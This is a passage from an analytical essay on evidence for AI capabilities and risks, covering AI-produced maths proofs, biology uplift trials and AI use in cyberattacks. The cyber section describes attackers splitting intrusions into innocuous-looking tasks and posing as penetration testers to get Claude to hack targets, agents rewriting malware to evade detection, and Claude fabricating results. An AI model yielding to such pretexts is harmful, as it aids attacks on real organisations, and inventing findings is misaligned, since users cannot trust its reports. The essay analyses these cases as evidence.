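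OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model found the proof. The company ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. Some groups tried to prove that blowup never happens, and others tried to prove that it can. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium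 Prize Problems* (2026).

Lean confirms the theorem but not this account of how OpenAI got it. Outsiders have to rely on the company for the number of agents, the hours they took and how much the staff steered them. OpenAI says its staff did some steering by choosing which problem to concentrate on and passing useful ideas from one group of agents to another.

### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The textbook method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that about n^2.81 operations are enough, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2.

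OpenAI's systems proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the grids being multiplied, is 9/4, or 2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes a trillion operations, the 2024 exponent gives about 3 billion, 9/4 gives 1 billion, and the hoped-for 2 would have given 100 million. Constant factors matter in practice, so the discovery won't speed up anyone's computer.

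The proof came in two parts. In October OpenAI published an argument that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, at least for complex numbers. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, lists the mathematicians who then reproduced or extended it, including Rafael Pass, who found an independent proof. On 24 November OpenAI published the second part, an argument that no method can do better. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and shows that this algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum on the resources such a network needs. Enough compression would take the network below that minimum, so the algorithm can't exist.

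By 5 December, outsiders had checked OpenAI's formal proof without relying on the company. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how Go Check Yourself rebuilt all 592 modules of the code and ran the proof through two checking programs, written in different programming languages, which both accepted it.

OpenAI may even have understated the importance of this paper. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed that the theorem about word lists answers a question about the size of logic circuits that had been open since the 1970s. According to Faisal, nobody at OpenAI had spotted this, which suggests that the company was not searching its results for anything to boast about.

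OpenAI's unformalised work has been less reliable. The matrix papers belong to a large collection that the company calls "raw research data". In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, after a sign error was discovered.

### Who deserves the credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on blowup for most of a year, with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for a version of the Euler equations. They felt they had to hurry because OpenAI had heard about their progress, and they published 12 hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

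Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI agrees that it began its effort because it heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. But it says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Scientific American reports that Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method, though its Navier–Stokes proof followed one similar to the pair's.

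The similarity doesn't prove copying, because both teams drew on published work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their technique adds infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the total blows up. The outside force in their version was too rough to meet the Millennium conditions, and the AI-assisted teams found ways to smooth it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two Spaniards the heroes of the story. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) complained that OpenAI's paper didn't cite them properly and asked whether nobody there had told the system to do a literature review. Douglas and colleagues also found that the Yang–Mills submission didn't properly credit the work it relied on. Such omissions don't affect whether a theorem is true, but they exaggerate the AI's contribution, which is a subtler form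 of Weil's mistake.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the practical question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on their unpublished discoveries. A proof checker can't settle that question, and OpenAI's denial is hard for outsiders to test.

### What the announcements are for

OpenAI said that it didn't intend to claim the Millennium Prize and that its goal was to report its models' progress. The computing cost more than the prize was worth, so the benefit to the company was presumably the attention and what its staff learned about the model.

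Many mathematicians objected to companies using mathematics as a benchmark for AI. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argued that solving a famous problem used to mark progress because whoever solved it had almost certainly understood something new, which others could then simplify and teach. When companies treat these problems as benchmarks, they argued, they rush out answers without that understanding and often without proper citations. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

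The declaration is also good evidence of what the systems can do, because its signatories had strong reason to downplay them but wrote that AI can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

Individual papers lend some support to their complaint about understanding. The set theorist Asaf Karagila had long promised a bottle of whisky to whoever settled a question about the Partition Principle. In October, OpenAI announced an answer with a large body of Lean code. Karagila found the accompanying paper muddled and badly referenced, and refused to send the bottle (Karagila, 2026, *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*).

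Not every leading mathematician agrees with the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) accepts that mathematics faces a crisis but denies that understanding must be everybody's main goal, since some mathematicians, including him, care at least as much about solving problems. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to models but has never paid him. His research group had hoped to study how people prove theorems and use what it learned to get computers to prove them, and he admits that the success of language models has removed much of the reason for that work.

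A company can also describe sound mathematics falsely, and checking every line of the mathematics won't reveal the error. In November, theHigherGeometer quoted a critic who called part of OpenAI's physics release "a publicity stunt". OpenAI had apparently described one construction as completing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. The critic said the construction had nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacked a Higgs field, which gives many of those particles their mass.

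### From theorems to danger

The 2026 proofs refute the idea that these systems can only rephrase what people have already written. If that were true, a computer-checked solution to Navier–Stokes should have been nearly impossible. The critics' best reply is that the agents relied on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But Buckmaster relied on it too, and the missing step was hard enough that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa hadn't found it. This reply is even weaker for matrix multiplication, where many experts expected a different answer.

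The proofs are much weaker evidence of danger. A system able to cause a catastrophe would probably be good at mathematics, but so would a harmless system trained for mathematics, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, writes that the model behind the October results might be a step toward general intelligence or might just exploit a field where software can check every answer. He argues that OpenAI didn't disclose enough to tell, and in particular gave no failure rate.

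One valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, however many attempts failed, but the failure rate matters a great deal when judging potential harm. An AI laboratory can easily discard a thousand bad proofs, while somebody trying to make a weapon loses time and materials with each failure and risks being discovered. AI also remains weaker at open-ended work, as Kapoor and colleagues noted, but hacking is closer to mathematics because an intruder usually learns quickly whether a method has worked. Skill at proving theorems may therefore carry over to hacking more readily than to biology, where an experiment can take weeks and fail for unknown reasons.

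## Biological weapons: trials of whether AI helps novices

Few people both want to kill thousands with a pathogen and have the training to make one. Several AI companies say their models might soon provide that training. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons to worry about biology in particular. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and laboratory materials have become cheaper and easier to buy, so a lack of know-how is now a larger part of the remaining barrier.

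A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds no danger. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than a control group does with ordinary tools such as web search. Reporting uplift only as a ratio can mislead, because a rise in the success rate from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold.

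Two trials published in January 2024 found little evidence that language models help. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and the web and some with the web alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the trials to date, reports p = 0.64 for the difference between the two groups. This means that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

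### The decision of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards that its published safety rules reserve for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but its rules require them for any model it hasn't shown to be well below that threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't certain of the risk but couldn't rule it out.

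The most direct evidence came from a trial of written plans, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card, the technical report published with the release. Groups of 8 to 10 hired participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Every participant still made errors that the markers classed as critical.

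Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 came in below the 2.8 cutoff, but the company declined to clear it, saying the result was too close. The margin of error, 13 points on each average, makes that decision easier to defend. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times.

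The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, was impossible to reach because the control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. Anthropic's alternative trigger was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since the most the score could rise was 75 points. On that reading, the trial could have cleared the model or been inconclusive, but it could not have confirmed the danger.

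Results on other tests were mixed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 27. But on one of two long virology exercises done entirely on a computer, it scored 0.83, just above the level at which Anthropic counts an ability as present.

OpenAI took a similar step that July, when it applied the "High" risk label from its own framework to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. Its executives had told Axios in June that they expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could guide a novice to severe harm but had turned on the safeguards anyway, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI repeated both the label and the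 disclaimer for GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven companies that July, listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, so OpenAI apparently didn't base its decision on a new one.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Someone with a written plan is still far from having a working weapon. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and basic tasks. It found no uplift, though both groups did surprisingly well. The nonprofit Active Site then ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, which is the best public evidence on whether AI helps novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

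The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. The five tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

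The AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4-series models, all without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 joined the list partway through. The rates below come from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
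|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The bottom row shows the outcome that the researchers had registered in advance as the main one. Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with AI either cutting success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

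Other results suggested that AI helped. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered one.

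Participants with and without AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The result also surprised most of the people who had tried to forecast it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters' median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists among them were the least accurate, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

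Anthropic co-sponsored the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also had a seat on the trial's advisory board. Outsiders worked with unfiltered models for two months and published a result that made the companies' products look less powerful. That isn't what we would expect if AI companies were funding research to exaggerate the danger.

### How a trial can miss a real effect

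The finding of no significant difference does not rule out a real one. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They recruited about 75 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a gap that size, but almost everyone in both groups failed.

With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 to pass the usual 5% test of significance. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI group would have been expected to succeed, and the researchers would most likely have reported no significant effect, as they did. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting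 a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

A null result has a 64% chance if AI doubles a novice's odds, and about a 95% chance if AI makes no difference. Someone who considered these equally likely before the trial should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. Someone evenly split between a tripling and no effect should lower their probability of a tripling to about 22%. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, and weak evidence against a moderate one.

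Moderate effects could still matter because they multiply across a chain of tasks. If AI raised the success rate at each of three independent steps by a quarter, the success rate for the whole chain would nearly double. An experiment in which one person in fifteen completes the chain would probably not detect this increase.

### Why other trials found more

AI does help novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of such problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary, puts accuracy at about 5% with only the internet and 17% with AI, so the ratio looks large partly because the baseline was low. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests, based on the two 2026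 trials, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up by doing and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the phrase lumps together very different skills. Basic hand skills take days or weeks to learn, as high-school students show every year, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes can take years. All three work at SecureBio, an organisation that exists because of this threat, but their distinction is fair. The trial gives it some support, since more than half the novices managed to grow cells without any AI.

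A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found a more mundane reason for the null result, which is that the models were often wrong. It examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, part of which is done entirely on a computer. The original paper recorded 56 of 60 participants as choosing suitable materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding. If all 60 had started from a correct choice and done equally well, about 25 would have finished the task.

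They might not have done equally well, since the people who saw through bad advice may have been more able. Still, the bad advice matters for how long the null result will hold. People's manual skill doesn't improve much from one year to the next, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes. One of the trial's organisers, in reflections published by METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. By the time the paper appeared, the models it described were two or three releases old. The forecasters nonetheless expected little change if the trial were repeated in 2026. Their median guess was that 7% of the AI group would succeed.

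People who already have training may be a more likely danger than novices, because they can tell when a model's answer is nonsense and have less left to learn by hand. In a planning trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, which Anthropic reported in 2026, those using AI averaged 0.64 and those without it averaged 0.37, though none of the plans was judged fully workable. No published trial seems to have tested experts in a laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five worrying biology cases among its users, and the people involved were scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*.

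Machines might also do some of the hands-on work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a set of computer-based biology tasks on which the leading models match or beat experts. It includes a demonstration in which a laboratory robot successfully carried out a routine procedure written by an OpenAI model. Companies have started testing for this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model can complete alone, using harmless organisms. A trial like Active Site's, which measures whether AI helps novices, can't show how much AI can do alone.

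### What the safeguards cost

The companies' safeguards are evidence about whether they believe the claim that the trials test. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers (separate AI systems that watch conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous biology content), payments to outsiders who find ways round them, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic describes the extra computing the classifiers need as "moderate" and concedes that they sometimes block legitimate questions.

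Outside researchers at RAND tested seven models on biological software for *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). The leading closed models, whose makers keep the underlying files private, frequently refused the work. Biologists are also customers the companies want. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promotes GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, and in the next paragraph warns about misuse of the same capabilities.

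The safeguards are some evidence that the companies believe the danger is real, because a company that thought it was imaginary would have little reason to annoy paying scientists. The evidence isn't very strong, though. Protecting a model from thieves makes commercial sense anyway, a reputation for caution is part of what Anthropic sells, and both companies released their models with filters on rather than holding them back.

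Saying "cannot rule out" was also convenient for Anthropic because it stopped short of saying that Opus 4 had reached this level. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing an earlier promise about what it would do on reaching the level. In the discussion, a reader wondered whether treating Opus 4 only "as if" it had reached the level meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken the promise.

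### Caution or an unfalsifiable claim

Acting on "cannot rule out" is ordinary caution. The forecasters' median estimate was a 0.3% chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The estimate rose to 0.7% assuming a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Even for the smallest outbreak that counts, that increase of 0.4 percentage points means an expected 400 deaths or $4 billion of damage. Filters with a moderate running cost are cheap by comparison. They also take months to build, so a company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would start late.

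A company's statement that it can't rule out a danger is not very informative unless the company has also said what would rule it out. Anthropic did specify this, and a model could pass its test, since Sonnet 4 did and was released with the ordinary safeguards. The company also reserved the right to relax the protections on Opus 4 if further study cleared the model. The claim was therefore falsifiable in principle, but it became less so when Opus 4 scored below the cutoff and Anthropic still did not rule out the danger.

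Companies used to clear their models by showing that the models scored below experts on written biology tests. METR points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer rule out a risk, whether or not novices gain anything in a laboratory. "Cannot rule out" will then be true of every new frontier model by default, and readers should infer almost nothing from it.

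Companies can also wrongly treat a small trial as evidence of safety. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether novices planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus got more help from its Beam model than from Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges a small sample and a large outlier, and then says "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". A small, noisy sample doesn't support that conclusion. Neither does the comparison, which can show whether Beam gives more help than an existing model but not whether either gives more help than a web search. Anthropic inferred from a handful of people that it should be careful, whereas Reflection inferred that neither model helped materially, which only a larger trial could have shown.

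METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year, with several models in each. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, one of the written tests that have become too easy for models.

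## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, and AI in real cyberattacks since

The biology trials measured what people could do with AI in an experiment. In computer security, attackers already use AI against real organisations, so there is harm to count. But often only the AI company has a record of what its model did in an attack, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the company's account.

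The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic wrote that in mid-September it detected a group using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs as well as write them, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into "a handful" of them. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic banned the group's accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

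The operators had built software that divided each attack into small jobs and handed them to copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators posed as security professionals testing a client's defences. Claude looked for weak points, wrote code to get through them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but didn't publish the calculation. The figure is plausible as a measure of labour. For one stage of an attack, Anthropic put Claude's work at one to four hours and the human operator's at two to ten minutes. Even one hour for Claude and ten minutes for the operator would give Claude about 86% of the time. But the figure is a poor measure of who was in charge, because people chose the targets, approved each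 break-in and decided what data to take. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such critical decisions per campaign.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outsiders could not check

Security companies that report an attack normally publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own records. Anthropic published none. A security specialist who goes by djnn wrote that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, made the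 same complaint and that Daniel Card called the whole thing "a marketing stunt".

Anthropic's report could have been better. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published a report, with technical indicators, on a different group that it believed was linked to China. Volexity concluded with high confidence that this group was using language models, partly because of the pace of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. This was outside evidence that such groups used AI, but not that AI could run most of an operation.

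Critics also pointed out that the attackers used ordinary tools. Anthropic had itself written that the operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source software and that the coordination was new. The objection is a good one against the claim that Claude invented a new kind of attack. It is weaker against the claim that AI makes attacks cheaper, because automation matters more when everybody can already get the tools. Card complained that many organisations have such bad passwords and so many unpatched servers that attackers wreck them with simple scripts, and if that is right, an AI attacker wouldn't need much skill to do the same.

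Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. His doubt was reasonable in 2025 because independent researchers had found AI agents relatively ineffective at automating attacks, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. It is much less plausible now because several companies' models broke into real outside systems during tests in 2026.

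Anthropic's record gave critics another reason for suspicion. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's head of security, said that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in Clinton's example the model appeared to have made up both the flaw and the fix. In the espionage announcement, Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Both mistakes made Anthropic's models look more powerful, as one would expect if the company were overhyping its products.

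After Senator Chris Murphy responded to Anthropic's report by calling for tougher regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun said Anthropic was using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar charge, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

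LeCun had an interest too, since Meta gave away models that anyone could download. Anthropic didn't use its report to ask for a law against such models, and the attackers it described used a closed one. But Anthropic could spot and ban them only because Claude runs on computers it controls, and a maker of closed models would benefit if senators noticed that. Anthropic also ended the report by recommending AI for defence and mentioned that its investigators used Claude extensively, but none of these interests is evidence for or against the attack having happened.

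### Later cases and better evidence

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic publication, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write that the group behind the 2025 campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They give the group 100 out of 100 on a risk scale that Anthropic designed. All three work on threats at Anthropic, so their paper does not independently confirm the company's original report.

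Anthropic's reporting on newer cases is easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives indicators of compromise for several groups, including internet addresses the attackers used. This answers the critics' main complaint for those groups, and it makes it seem more likely that Anthropic chose to leave indicators out in 2025 than that it had to.

In one of the new cases, a Russian-speaking operator's activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine and European governments, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency. When security software recognised the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it passed undetected. The operator also stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi,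 using a method Microsoft had described in a July report. This overlap is good evidence that the attacks were real, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work Claude did.

Anthropic suspects that the criminals in other cases belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In another breach, they copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. They also claimed they could control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which is the closest any of these cases came to physical danger.

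Anthropic acknowledges that it picked the most notable cases and that they aren't typical. It also tries to judge how much AI added to each attack, but it has no control group, unlike the biology trials. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were stealing data on a large scale before language models could help them. They might have carried out many of these thefts anyway, with more people or more slowly.

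In May 2026, Google also reported finding what it believed was the first AI-developed exploit (a working method of using a software flaw to break in) for a flaw that the software's maker didn't yet know about. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reported that a criminal group had planned to use it widely. Google said its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, then promoted its own AI security tools. Google has a financial interest in how these claims are received, since it sells AI and security products and is a major investor in Anthropic.

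### What the wider counts show

Individual cases can't show whether AI is changing the total amount of harm. The most relevant attempt to find out is *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Researchers and companies disclosed 5,045 software vulnerabilities (security flaws) in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of these vulnerabilities. Google distinguishes zero-days, which attackers exploit before the maker knows about them, from n-days, which the maker has disclosed and patched but attackers can still exploit on computers without the patch. The monthly averages in the table come from *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), and the n-day row is the difference between the two.

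| Flaws that attackers exploited, per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | about 2.5 | about 7 |

Most of the growth was therefore in flaws that already had a patch. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch repaired and attack whoever hasn't installed it. The zero-day figure also depends heavily on August, when there were 22. The other seven months averaged about 9, barely above the 2025 level.

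Google found that half of the flaws it thought AI had discovered would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes the gap to researchers pointing AI agents at important systems, where serious flaws are more likely to turn up, so it may not mean that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws. Google described confirmed attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

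The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws it credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) cautions that the main AI programs for finding flaws started only in April and May. A bigger limitation is that VulnCheck counted flaws that people, presumably mostly defenders, found with AI and then disclosed, so the rate doesn't measure how often attackers use AI themselves. And if the rate stays at 1.3% while the number of flaws doubles, attackers will exploit twice as many.

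Security firms give different estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws. VulnCheck's median time from the publication of a flaw to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a mean of minus seven days, which implies that attackers often strike a week before a patch exists (Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*). The two firms use different measures, and a mean can fall below zero if enough attacks come before the patch. But in VulnCheck's data, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

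### Police, insurers and incident responders

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on nearly a hundred contributors, including incident responders, police forces and insurance brokers, and covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of the breaches with a known starting point, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time. That change alone doesn't show whether AI played a part. Organisations had also become slower to fix critical flaws, taking a median of 43 days compared with 32 the year before.

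The evidence in Verizon's report mostly undercuts dramatic claims about AI in cyberattacks. When attackers used AI to develop malware, they nearly always reproduced well-known techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare ones. The report's motto for defenders was "Refinement, not revolution." Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), used stronger language, saying that AI was "fundamentally reshaping" the industry.

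Verizon worked with Anthropic to analyze how attackers use AI, studying users Anthropic had banned from Claude. Citing Verizon to confirm Anthropic's findings on this subject therefore counts much of the same evidence twice. Under 1% of the 793 banned users in Verizon's report were rated a high or critical risk, according to the security blog jcmunera.pages.dev.

Guru and colleagues used a slightly larger set of 832 accounts and instead emphasised the share rated medium risk or above, which rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation, especially writing malware. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network they had entered, as the 2025 espionage group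 did.

Victims filed 22,364 complaints involving AI with the FBI in 2025 and reported losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Those losses were about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported to the bureau that year. The cases are largely fraud, and investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Victims may not know whether the scammer used AI. The FBI thinks its figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

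### Why the real share is uncertain

Some errors in these counts exaggerate AI's role. Defenders now look for AI in attacks, so they find more of it. More disclosed flaws also give attackers more to exploit, whether or not they use AI, although AI still contributes to those attacks if it found the flaws.

Investigators can also miss AI's role, because a command in a victim's records usually looks the same whether a person or a model issued it. Volexity warned that no single piece of evidence can prove that an attacker used a language model. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company. Nobody has a good estimate of how many attackers do this, so the share of attacks involving AI could be well above what anyone has recorded.

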